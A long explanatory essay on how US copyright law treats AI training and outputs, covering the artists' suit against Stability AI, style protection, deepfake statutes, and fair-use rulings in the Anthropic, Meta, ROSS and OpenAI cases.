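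The AP decision has not become a general rule against free-riding. In 1938 the Supreme Court abandoned the kind of federal judge-made law the decision rested on. In 1997 a federal appeals court in New York allowed Motorola to send live basketball scores to pagers without the league's consent, and limited claims like AP's to cases where a direct competitor takes time-sensitive facts on a scale that threatens the original service. A news publisher might still be able to use such a claim against an AI system that summarises that morning's reporting, but an illustrator would struggle to, because drawings are not time-sensitive.

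### The artists' own lawsuit

In January 2023, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the artists Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz took the grievance to federal court in San Francisco. They filed a proposed class action on behalf of artists against Stability AI, the image generator company Midjourney, and DeviantArt, an online art community that had added a generator built on Stable Diffusion. Their complaint called Midjourney's product a "collage tool".

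Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the artists' lawsuit in October 2023 but let them try again. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (2023), he noted that McKernan and Ortiz had not registered their images and that their own lawyer had given up their copyright claims at the hearing. Andersen could sue only over the sixteen collections she had registered. Two of the three artists therefore lost their copyright claims over whom the rule protects, before anyone had examined what Stability did.

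The boldest theory in the complaint was that every image Stable Diffusion makes is an infringing derivative work, because it derives from copied images. Yet the plaintiffs conceded in the same complaint that no output was likely to closely match any particular training image. Orrick found it implausible that every training image was under copyright. He also doubted that a derivative work claim could survive without substantial similarity between the output and the original. If the theory had succeeded, every image from Stable Diffusion would have been unlawful, including those that resembled no artist's work.

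Only the narrow claim that Stability had copied Andersen's registered pictures for training survived. Her evidence was thin, a search for her name on the website Have I Been Trained, but Orrick thought it was enough to begin with, given that LAION had scraped five billion images. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Andersen had not yet proved her claim.

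The artists refiled with seven more plaintiffs, better evidence and a fourth defendant, the AI company Runway. They quoted Stability's chief executive, who had said the company compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. They also cited research in which Stable Diffusion had reproduced training images. DeviantArt replied that the researchers had tested 350,000 of the most duplicated images and found only 109 near-copies, about 0.03 per cent. Orrick declined to weigh that argument before the parties had gathered evidence. His *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) let copyright claims proceed against all four companies, including the theory that the model itself is a copy, even if it holds the pictures only as mathematical representations.

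The claims that came closest to what artists say in public did worst:

- **Payment.** The artists pleaded unjust enrichment. Orrick dismissed the claim because the federal Copyright Act displaces state-law claims that protect equivalent rights. The artists answered that they really meant the companies' profit from mimicking their style and reputation, but they had not put that in the complaint.
- **Credit.** A federal statute forbids removing a copyright owner's name or notice from a work in order to help infringement. Orrick held that the claim required an output identical to the original, while noting that courts disagree on the point.
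- **Permission.** DeviantArt's members said the site had broken its terms of service by adopting a model trained on their scraped uploads. Orrick found nothing in the terms that stopped the site from using a tool somebody else had made, even if it knew where the pictures came from.

Two claims against Midjourney did better under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. Midjourney's chief executive had posted a list of about 4,700 artists to promote the styles its product could produce, and five of the plaintiffs were on it. Orrick let them argue that customers might think they had endorsed the product. He also allowed a claim that Midjourney reproduced their "trade dress", a distinctive overall look that buyers associate with one source. He stressed that nobody can own "gritty fantasy paintings", and he acknowledged a leading treatise's view that courts have almost uniformly refused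 trademark protection for an artist's style. The trade dress claim survived because of the names and how the artists said the model used them, and it could easily fail on the evidence.

Gathering that evidence has taken years. According to the parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), Stability handed over about 100 terabytes of training data in more than 260,000 files, with no index. The artists estimate that their class numbers in the millions. The companies say that individual questions, such as who owns which picture, would outweigh the common ones. In July 2025 a magistrate judge barred the artists' expert, Dr Zhao, from seeing the companies' confidential source code, calling Zhao a "functional competitor" (Law360, *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al*). *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (Orrick, 2025) upheld the restriction but still allowed Zhao to testify.

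Judge Orrick has postponed the summary judgment hearing twice this year. The first delay, from November 2026 to 17 February 2027, put the case last on the law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World's list of coming fair use rulings. On 28 September 2026 he moved the hearing again, to 29 September 2027, as PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports. At that hearing he will also consider whether the case can proceed as a class action. The case, the first copyright class action against image-generator companies, will be more than four and a half years old by then. He has set no trial date and wrote that he does not expect to allow more delay.

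### Five cases

The same five parts give very different results for five things that people commonly call theft.

| What happened | Protected person | Forbidden act | Proof | Exception | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user makes a family portrait in Studio Ghibli's style | Nobody, for style alone | None | Not applicable | None needed | None |
| A developer trains on a registered drawing | Copyright owner | Copying the file | The drawing's presence in the training data | Fair use | Statutory damages, if registered in time |
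| A developer trains on an unregistered drawing | The owner, who must register an American work before suing | Copying the file | The same, plus the owner's loss or the developer's profit | Fair use | Actual loss and profits |
| A model produces a near-copy | Copyright owner | Reproducing protected expression | Comparison of the two pictures, and evidence of copying | Fair use, such as parody | Damages and a court order |
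| A developer downloads a novel from a pirate site | Copyright owner | Making the pirated copy | Download records | Fair use, with the source of the copy in dispute | Statutory damages, if registered in time |

The Ghibli pictures caused the most public anger of the five. In March 2025 OpenAI released a new image generator in ChatGPT, and users flooded social media with photographs redrawn in the style of the Japanese animation studio. OpenAI said it blocked requests for the style of individual living artists but allowed broader studio styles. Copyright law does not make that distinction. A picture of Totoro, a Ghibli character, could infringe, but a wedding picture in soft greens with large-eyed guests does not. Later that year, CODA, a Japanese anti-piracy group whose members include Ghibli, wrote to OpenAI to object to training on its members' works without permission, which, unlike imitating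 a style, can fall under copyright law.

Legislators have good reason to hesitate before protecting style. Former Ghibli staff founded Studio Ponoc in 2015, and its film *Mary and the Witch's Flower* looks much like a Ghibli film. A right in the style would have given Ghibli a claim against its own former animators. Legislators could apply the right only to machine-made pictures, but they would still have to decide which features make up a style, how many of them a picture may share, and what happens when two artists draw alike.

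When an image is registered, the dispute moves to fair use and whether the suit was filed in time. EVOX Productions is suing Stability, Runway, DeviantArt and the model-hosting company Hugging Face over about 104,000 car photographs. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), three of the defendants argue that training was fair use, that EVOX sued too late and that the outputs copy only a photographic "look". The last argument may defeat a claim over outputs, but not one over the copies made for training.

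Suppose a scraper collects fox drawings by two illustrators on the same day, but only one illustrator has registered the copyright in time. If training turns out to infringe, only that illustrator can claim statutory damages, and none of the moral arguments about consent, credit or payment explains the difference. Registration gives courts a dated record of who claims what, but artists who find the requirement arbitrary have a point. Unregistered pictures can still help as evidence. Judge Orrick let the artists use theirs to show that their work was probably in the training data.

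A near-copy is the easiest wrong to see, but it can be unclear who committed it. If the user who typed the request made the copy, the company is liable only for its part in the user's infringement. In March 2026 the Supreme Court limited that kind of liability for internet service providers, and Midjourney has relied on the ruling to try to narrow a suit by Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal. The studios answer that the ruling still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The argument also matters to the Andersen plaintiffs, because more than a year before the ruling, Orrick allowed them to pursue a claim that Stability induced infringement.

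The everyday sense of "stolen" best fits a pirated novel, since the developer took a copy from someone who had no right to supply it. This kind of case has also produced the largest payment so far, Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors.

### What anger is good for

Hogarth's Act began with angry artists, and their anger was Parliament's only reason to consider engravings. Anger also brings plaintiffs forward. Without Andersen and her colleagues, nobody outside Stability would be looking through those 100 terabytes, and the companies would not have had to defend their methods under oath.

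Outrage can also be evidence of a harm that doesn't appear in sales figures. The participant who called training an "invasion of privacy" was describing an injury that a court would miss if it counted only lost licence fees. But outrage is a poor measure of how large a harm is. The Ghibli pictures drew far more of it than EVOX's 104,000 car photographs, although EVOX has the better legal claim. People react to the outputs because they can see them, but most of the copying happens on servers.

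Legislators moved quickly on fakes. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which the governor signed in March 2024 after barely two months in the legislature, added voice to an existing state right over a person's name and likeness. It covers a recognisable voice, real or simulated, and lets record companies sue on behalf of artists under exclusive contract. The act also applies to anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission, so it probably doesn't cover a general music generator. It makes exceptions for news, criticism and parody.

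Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in about eleven months. The House vote was 409 to 2, and President Trump signed the Act in May 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from real images. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Digital rights groups made the fair criticism that the Act does too little to deter false requests, but this did not slow its passage.

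Both statutes easily settle who is protected and what is forbidden, questions that "AI steals art" leaves open. They protect the person whose face or voice is faked. The forbidden act produces something a judge can look at or listen to, so proving it doesn't require access to the training data. Tennessee lawmakers could also build on an existing right, and courts elsewhere had already dealt with imitation. In 1988 a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue Ford over a commercial in which another singer copied her voice. The statutes also put little burden on AI companies, since hardly any legitimate business depends on faking a named person without consent, whereas every large model depends on training.

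The NO FAKES Act shows how quickly rules become harder to write as their subject widens. Senators released a draft in 2023 and reintroduced the bill in April 2025, with support from record labels, actors, YouTube and OpenAI, but it has not become law. It would give everyone in the United States a federal right over digital replicas of their voice or likeness, so its drafters have to deal with documentaries, satire, dead performers, contracts that sign the right away, platforms' duties to remove material, and state laws such as Tennessee's. Critics fear that platforms would take down lawful parody to be safe. The bill protects identifiable individuals, but a statute on training would have to settle the same kinds of questions for billions of works, many with no known owner, each of which may have contributed almost nothing to the trained model.

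## Whether training is fair use in United States courts

Congress has passed no statute on training, so in the United States the copies that developers make without permission are lawful only if the fair use defence covers them. Developers usually rest that defence on the first of the four fair use factors, the purpose of the copying, and argue that training a model on a novel serves a different purpose from reading it. Two federal judges in California accepted that argument for books in June 2025. In September 2026 the first appeals court to consider AI training rejected a fair use defence, but the defendant's product was a search engine that did not generate text.

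### What counts as a different purpose

Judges call a use transformative when the copier's purpose differs from that of the original work. The Supreme Court adopted the idea in 1994, in a case about the rap group 2 Live Crew's parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". The justices asked whether the new work merely replaces the original or adds "something new, with a further purpose or different character".

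Copying can meet the test even when the text is unchanged. Google scanned millions of library books so that people could search them for a phrase and read short "snippets" around it. In 2015 the federal appeals court in New York held that this was fair use, because finding out which books mention something is a different activity from reading them. AI companies like the decision because Google was a commercial company that copied whole books without asking the authors.

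The Supreme Court narrowed the idea of transformative use in 2023, in the case about Warhol's silkscreen of Prince. Goldsmith, the photographer, had let *Vanity Fair* use her photograph once, for $400, as the basis for a Warhol illustration, but Warhol made a whole series from it. After Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company paid the Warhol Foundation $10,000 to put another image from the series on a cover, and paid Goldsmith nothing. The Foundation argued that Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning, as a comment on celebrity.

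In Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith, the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that a new meaning alone was not enough to tip the first fair use factor in the copier's favor. Goldsmith and the Foundation were both offering magazines a portrait of Prince to go with a story about him. The majority held that when a copier shares the original's purpose and is making money, the first factor will probably weigh against fair use unless the copier has some other justification. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, warning that the ruling would make it harder for artists to build on earlier work.

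Much now depends on how a judge describes an image generator's purpose. Suppose a generator was trained on a picture-book illustration of a fox in a raincoat. If the generator's purpose is to turn any written request into any kind of picture, it has little in common with the illustration's purpose. If its purpose is to supply pictures to people who would otherwise hire an illustrator, the two purposes are nearly as close as those of Warhol's cover and Goldsmith's photograph. Both descriptions are accurate. The *Warhol* majority could choose the narrow one because it was judging a single magazine licence, and it gave little guidance on a product with thousands of uses.

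### Two rulings on books

Three authors, led by the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Judge William Alsup found in his *Order on Fair Use* that Anthropic had bought printed books, torn off the bindings and scanned every page, and had also taken copies from pirate sites. Anthropic kept all the copies in a "central library" and picked sets of books from there for training.

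Alsup treated the library and the training as separate uses. He did not excuse the pirated library copies, but he held that training was fair use and called it "transformative—spectacularly so". He reasoned that the model had learned the patterns of written language to produce new text, much as a reader who hopes to become a writer does. The plaintiffs had not claimed that Claude gave its users copies of their books, and he indicated that the case would have been different if they had.

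The authors also complained that Claude would produce competing books. Alsup answered that this was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books.

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Richard Kadrey. He agreed that training was highly transformative, because people read the authors' books for entertainment or education, whereas Meta copied them to build Llama, a model that can edit an email, translate a passage or write a skit. Experts who tried to make Llama reproduce the plaintiffs' books got no more than about 50 words from any one book.

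But Chhabria thought the comparison with schoolchildren was a bad one, because teaching children to write does not let one person turn out countless competing books in a tiny fraction of the usual time. In his view, a transformative purpose does not by itself make training fair use, and training without permission will often be unlawful because of market dilution, the harm done by a flood of competing AI works. Meta won because the plaintiffs had offered almost no evidence of that harm.

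Chhabria's objection to Alsup's comparison concerns the scale of the competition. This bears on market harm but does not suggest that Meta's purpose was the same as a novelist's, so he could reject the comparison and still agree with Alsup about purpose. The comparison has a different weakness as an argument about purpose, because a child who reads a library book makes no copy and so needs no defence, while a developer has to copy a book before a model can process it. The Copyright Office made a similar point in its 2025 study, which said that a student could not copy every book in a library and call it fair use.

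The comparison with human readers is right on one point. Alsup wrote that making people pay each time they draw on a book they have read "would be unthinkable", and an author who objects only to what the model learned is asking for more than copyright gives against human readers. Authors have a stronger argument when they object to the copying of their books.

Both cases concerned books and general-purpose chatbots, and no appeals court will review Alsup's ruling, because Anthropic settled. The maker of an image generator may find it harder to show a transformative purpose, since its users want pictures and the artists suing it sell pictures. The Copyright Office thought that training a general model on a large, varied collection would often be transformative. It was much more doubtful about a model trained on one kind of work to make things for the same audience. A developer who trained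 a model on picture-book illustrations to sell picture-book illustrations would be in that position, which is close to the Warhol Foundation's.

### A search engine built from Westlaw's notes

The appeals court's decision in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* concerns a much smaller product than Claude or Llama. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes it as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), sets out the facts.

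Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded ROSS after entering an IBM competition. Its search engine took a lawyer's question in plain language and returned relevant passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which have no copyright. The software needed examples to learn which passages answered which questions. ROSS hired LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant.

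LegalEase's writers turned thousands of Westlaw's headnotes into questions. Headnotes are short statements of the points of law in a case, and Westlaw's editors write them and link each one to the passage it comes from. For these questions, the passage that LegalEase's writers labelled "great" was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. ROSS's software was therefore learning a skill very similar to the one Westlaw's editors had used.

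ROSS's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording closely matched the memo questions but differed from the opinions they summarised. Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge who was handling the trial, compared the texts himself. For the 2,243 headnotes at issue, he found the copying so plain that no reasonable juror could deny it. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he said he needed no expert because he was "an ordinary user of Westlaw headnotes". His February 2025 opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware revised parts of his 2023 opinion, in which he had left fair use to a jury.

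Bibas applied *Warhol* and found that ROSS had copied commercially, to build a competitor. The Third Circuit affirmed. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and wrote that ROSS had aspired to be a "direct competitor" and had used the headnotes for a "highly similar purpose". The evidence was unusually clear, because ROSS had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

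ROSS relied on software cases about intermediate copying. Courts had excused companies that copied a rival's program to find out how it worked, if they had no other way to get at its unprotected parts and kept the rival's code out of the finished product. ROSS likewise never showed its users a headnote. Bibas replied that those cases concerned computer code and that the copying in them had been necessary. ROSS could have paid lawyers to write questions without looking at Westlaw. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that the judges and lawyers at the June 2026 appeal hearing spent some time on whether ROSS's copying had been necessary.

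Requiring necessity may be stricter than the Supreme Court has been. In 2021 the Court held that it was fair use for Google to copy part of the Java programming language into its Android phones so that programmers could use commands they already knew. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, a critique of Bibas's ruling, points out that other smartphones ran well without the copied code. Google's copying was therefore useful but not necessary for making a phone.

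### How far the ROSS decision reaches

Montgomery-Reeves noted that ROSS's system was not generative AI, since it created no new expression and only returned existing passages. Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying* reports that Thomson Reuters had itself told the court "This is not a generative AI case" and acknowledged that such copying might be fair in some other cases. The court therefore didn't decide whether training a chatbot or an image generator is fair use.

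It is less clear why the distinction should matter, or which side it helps. Sag called Bibas's version of it murky, and complained that Bibas had not dealt with earlier cases on plagiarism detection and library digitisation. The makers of those tools also copied whole works without generating anything, and they won. A developer can argue that a generative model is more transformative than ROSS's search engine because it makes something new, but a copyright owner can answer that it is also more dangerous, because the new text or picture may compete with the originals.

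*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) presents the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. The best support for that view is that ROSS lost even though its users saw only public judicial opinions. A company therefore can't assume that training is fair merely because its product never displays the works it copied.

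Developers can argue persuasively, though, that their case is different because ROSS copied from the company it meant to replace, to do the same job for the same customers. Hardly anyone subscribes to Claude instead of buying a particular novel. The decision looks more threatening to specialised products, such as a news summariser trained on one publisher's articles, than to general chatbots.

Authors Alliance, a non-profit group for authors who want their work to circulate widely, criticized the decision from the other direction. Its article *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), by Dave Hansen, argues that the court got merger wrong and did "a disservice to fair use". Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect a form of words when there are only a few ways to express the idea behind it. Headnotes are an obvious place to apply the rule, because Westlaw's editors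 must state a point of law accurately, preferably in no more than 800 characters, and generally follow the court's own language. If each headnote is protected, a competitor may struggle to state the same law without infringing.

The worry is reasonable, but it is weaker for these headnotes. Bibas kept only those that clearly differed from the opinions, so the editors had evidently stated the same law in other words. The criticism of the fair use ruling seems stronger, to the extent that the ruling discourages research tools that show people only public documents.

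Five months earlier, in April 2026, the same appeals court took a more generous view of copying in another legal database. UpCodes publishes building codes and standards, including standards written by a private body, ASTM, that legislators have adopted as law. The court refused to order UpCodes to stop while ASTM's lawsuit continued. According to *Court Rules in Favor of Public Access to Information*, it agreed that UpCodes' use was transformative because the company had the "distinct objective" of giving the public free access to the law. UpCodes did better than ROSS even though it showed the copied text to everyone and ROSS showed none of it, which suggests that the judges cared more about each company's purpose than about how much protected text reached the public.

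ROSS, which has since gone out of business, has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case. Its lawyers argue that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

### The Justice Department takes OpenAI's side

On 1 September 2026, four weeks before the ROSS decision, the Department of Justice filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) in New York, where a single court is handling the lawsuits of *The New York Times*, other publishers and book authors against OpenAI. The statement divides the making of a language model into collecting works, copying them to train the model, and offering the model to users, who receive its outputs. The Department took a position only on training, which it called "exceedingly transformative". It argued that *Times* journalists write to inform and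 entertain readers, while OpenAI copies the articles to build a system that can respond to almost anything.

The *Times* alleges that OpenAI's models can generate portions of its articles. The Department conceded that outputs which reconstruct a protected work may not be transformative, but said that courts can judge them individually and should not count them against the claim that training is fair use. It relied on the Google Books case, in which the judges separately assessed the search function, the snippets and the copies given to libraries. It also cited *Warhol* for the rule that the same copying may be fair for one purpose but not another.

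The Department criticised Judge Chhabria for treating training and outputs as one continuous use. It illustrated its objection with Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. The Department argued that if learning and writing were a single use, Didion would have owed Hemingway something every time she published.

Didion is a better example than Alsup's schoolchildren because she made copies. But she was one person typing for private practice, so her example is of little use to a judge considering a company that copies the work of nearly every living author to build a product for sale.

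The Department also applied its split between training and outputs unevenly. It called the harm that future outputs might do to the market "simply not relevant" to whether training is fair. A few pages later it counted benefits of training that also come from outputs, such as helping people write stories, compose songs and produce scripts. A court could consistently exclude outputs or consider them, but it would need a reason to consider only their benefits. The claim about purpose has the same problem, because a model that never produced an output would have no purpose.

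Even so, the split is useful in practice. If a model reproduces one article in a million answers, condemning the whole training process would be harsh, and an order against that kind of output might be enough. The split is much less useful when the purpose of the training is to copy expression in outputs, as it would be if a company trained a model on song lyrics to sell a lyrics service.

The Department filed the statement under a federal law that lets it "attend to the interests of the United States" in any suit, and the statement does not bind the judge. The Department told the court that the Copyright Office's contrary view "does not warrant deference", citing a 2024 Supreme Court decision that judges should interpret statutes for themselves. The same principle applies to the Department's own view. Some of its arguments concern national policy, such as keeping up with foreign competitors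 and stopping the largest companies from dominating because only they could afford licences. These may be good reasons for Congress to act, but they are only loosely connected to the four factors. The Department took no position on whether licensing would be feasible.

ROSS told the Third Circuit about the statement before the court ruled. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support ROSS's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. ROSS then lost, but its search engine was so different from a chatbot that the result is weak evidence of how judges will treat the Department's argument in New York.

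### The cases still waiting for an answer

The New York court had not ruled on fair use by November 2026. On 6 November it approved 56 amicus briefs, a very large number for a trial court. The *Times*'s allegations about outputs make the case harder for OpenAI than *Bartz* was for Anthropic. OpenAI says it has taken steps to prevent its models from reproducing substantial parts of the works they trained on. The judge may have to decide whether any failures weigh against fair use for the training itself or only for the outputs.

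Judge Eumi Lee in San Jose, California, may answer a similar question sooner. Three music publishers, Universal, Concord and ABKCO, are suing Anthropic over the lyrics to 499 songs. In March 2026 they asked Lee for summary judgment that Anthropic infringed their copyrights by training Claude on the lyrics and through Claude's outputs. They also asked her to rule that neither was fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). The Recording Industry Association of America and several musicians' groups offered a brief supporting the publishers, which is listed on ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*.

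Anthropic asked for summary judgment in April. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) summarises its two main arguments, that training on the lyrics is fair use and that users, not the company, cause Claude to produce any lyrics. Anthropic also said it had no particular need for these lyrics among the billions of texts it used.

According to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026), the publishers used that admission in August to argue that a company that did not need their lyrics cannot justify copying them, and that Claude's ability to print lyrics shows why Anthropic took them. Anthropic replied in September that building a general-purpose model required essentially all the text publicly available on the web, and that it had collected the lyrics as a byproduct, according to PayAuthors'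 *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026).

The two sides disagree about whether copying must be necessary for each work or only for the collection as a whole. If a court considers one song at a time, nearly every developer would fail, because hardly any single work is necessary to a model trained on billions of texts. If the court considers the whole collection, nearly every developer would pass, and no owner could object that a developer might have managed without that owner's work. The ROSS case offers little help, because ROSS copied a few thousand notes from one source and had an obvious substitute. The illustrator with the fox would face the same problem in a case against an image generator.

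Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) listed the hearing for 15 July, but it took place on 21 October. Lee appeared open to Anthropic's defence of training and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics, which combine existing songs, might also be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a second hearing on 30 October she was less patient, calling Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complaining that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

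Judges' remarks at a hearing are a poor guide to the ruling, and these point in both directions. But her frustration suggests that she distinguishes between a lyric that Claude repeats word for word, a mixture of several songs and a wholly new lyric, and that she may not judge them all alike. The court had not ruled on fair use by early December 2026.

In a second suit, the publishers accuse Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of copying lyrics from more than 20,000 songs. A judge dismissed those claims on 4 November but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

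## Market harm and how it can be proved

A developer whose purpose is transformative can still lose on the fourth fair use factor, the effect of the copying on the market for the original work or on its value. Copyright owners say that training harms that market in three ways. A chatbot may reproduce a song or an article for people who would otherwise have gone to a licensed source. A developer who trains without permission may deprive the owner of a licence fee. AI-generated books and pictures may also crowd out human ones even when they copy nobody's expression, a harm called market dilution.

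Some real losses don't count as harm under copyright law. In the case about 2 Live Crew's parody, the Supreme Court said that a parody that kills demand for a song, like a harsh review that closes a play, gives the owner no claim. For losses that do count, judges ask what would happen if everyone copied as the defendant did, so an author doesn't have to trace each lost sale to one company. Although the developer has the burden of proof, an owner with no evidence to counter the developer's sales figures or chat logs is likely to lose, as the authors suing Meta did.

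### Outputs that replace a work

Both sides accept that a model can harm the market for a work by giving users a copy of it. The copyright owner has to show that users can get protected expression from the model, that they would use it instead of the original, and that this happens often enough to matter.

OpenAI has used its own records to dispute the last of these points. MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026) reports that the company told the New York court that at most 0.00007 per cent of ChatGPT conversations reproduced text from the plaintiffs' books, typically a few dozen words. In the newspapers' cases, OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million conversations, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The publishers'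 figure counts articles that went into the models, so it proves copying but doesn't show that the newspapers lost readers.

OpenAI's figure implies that about one conversation in 1.4 million reproduces a fragment of the plaintiffs' books. Even at a billion conversations a day, that would be some 700 fragments a day across all the books. A few dozen words won't replace a novel, though they could be the whole chorus of a song. The logs come from a product that OpenAI had designed to avoid reproducing text, so they are better evidence about lost sales than about what the models have memorised.

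Market harm from summaries is harder to judge. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's summaries of the authors' books are no different from those that anyone can read free online. In the Google Books case, the New York appeals court accepted that a snippet might cost the author a sale by satisfying a reader who needed one fact, but it refused to count that loss because copyright doesn't protect facts. But in 1998 the same court ruled against the publisher of a trivia book about the sitcom *Seinfeld*, because the scriptwriters had made up the "facts" in it. A detailed summary of a thriller's plot may therefore hurt OpenAI more in court than a summary of a news report.

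The newspapers have striking evidence of their own, which a jury might find hard to forget. Law360's *'Astonishing Theft'* reports that unsealed documents show Microsoft and OpenAI employees expected AI tools trained on news to replace publishers, and that one Microsoft director called it "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". But readers could abandon a newspaper because a chatbot tells them the facts, which the newspaper doesn't own. The chatbot may also have fetched that morning's web page instead of relying on its training. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued in a brief supporting neither side that the training was probably fair use but that fetching and reproducing pages probably was not, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

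### The lost licence fee

Developers call the argument about lost licence fees circular because, like the claim of unjust enrichment, it assumes that they owed a fee. A judge who counts the missing fee as harm when deciding whether training is fair use has already assumed the answer. By the same reasoning, any fair use would cause harm, since a critic who quotes three lines of a novel could always have paid for them.

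Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about much else, but both refused to count lost training fees as market harm. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, made the same objection in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026). They called the suggestion that researchers should license their training data "both circular and functionally impracticable", because the owners of web pages are too many and too scattered to bargain with.

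Owners have a reasonable answer in the rulings of the appeals court that binds the judge in the OpenAI cases. In 1994 that court ruled on scientists at the oil company Texaco who had photocopied journal articles for their files. It counted the publishers' lost fees as harm because publishers had already set up a clearing house that sold permission to photocopy. The court limited this rule to markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The limit protects a critic who quotes three lines of a novel, since hardly anyone sells licences to quote a novel in a hostile review. In 2018 the same court ruled against TVEyes, a company that let its subscribers search and watch recorded television, partly because customers' willingness to pay showed that Fox News had lost a chance to sell the same access.

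To use these cases, an owner must show that somebody buys training licences for the same kind of work. The Copyright Alliance (2026) told the New York court that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, replied that some of those deals were for access to files or an end to litigation, and so don't prove that a wider market exists. He also argued that no owner can control the market for a transformative use. The appeals court took the same view in 2006, when it refused to count a lost fee for Grateful Dead concert posters because a history of the band had reproduced them at a small size for a transformative purpose.

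The licence argument in New York probably depends on how the judge sees the purpose of training. Texaco's scientists kept the articles to read them, which is what the publishers sold them for. However many companies sign licensing deals, those deals count as evidence of market harm only if training is more like that use than like the use of the concert posters.

The licensing deals make the argument less circular than developers suggest, because they existed before any ruling. Some circularity remains, since companies sign partly because they might lose in court, and a ruling for OpenAI would shrink the market that the judge was supposed to be observing. In its May 2025 study, the Copyright Office tried to avoid the problem by considering each type of work separately. It would count unlicensed training against the developer where licences are available or feasible, and would find no market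 to harm where the barriers to licensing are insurmountable. This approach favours record labels, but an illustrator with forty drawings, whom no developer has ever offered a licence, may be unable to show any market harm.

Judge Bibas went further in Thomson Reuters's favor. He counted harm to a potential market for AI training data and thought it made no difference whether the company had used its own notes to train AI. He also found that the two companies' products competed directly, so his ruling relied less on the training-data market than an illustrator's claim would.

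### The argument over dilution

The Copyright Office was the first official body to back market dilution. It admitted to being in "uncharted territory" but noted that the statute refers to the "effect" of the use on the potential market, without limiting the kind of effect. It reasoned that if thousands of AI romance novels go on sale, people will buy fewer of the human-written ones used to train the model. Music streaming services pay artists from shared pools of royalties, so AI tracks that attract listeners can reduce everyone else's share. The Office even thought that outputs in an author's style could count as market harm, although copyright does not protect style.

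Chhabria adopted the theory weeks later and expected it to decide many cases. He thought the effect would vary by author, since AI novels would hardly reduce Agatha Christie's sales but could keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. Alsup, by contrast, thought the Copyright Act promotes original works and does not protect authors from competition.

Both judges would agree that a new AI novel that copies no one's work does not infringe copyright. They disagree about whether the sales it takes from other books can count against the company that copied books to build the model. Chhabria's view did not affect the result even in his own case, since Meta won. The law professor Edward Lee (2025) told senators that he disagreed with Chhabria's passage on this question and that it was dicta, meaning remarks the judge did not need to make to decide the case.

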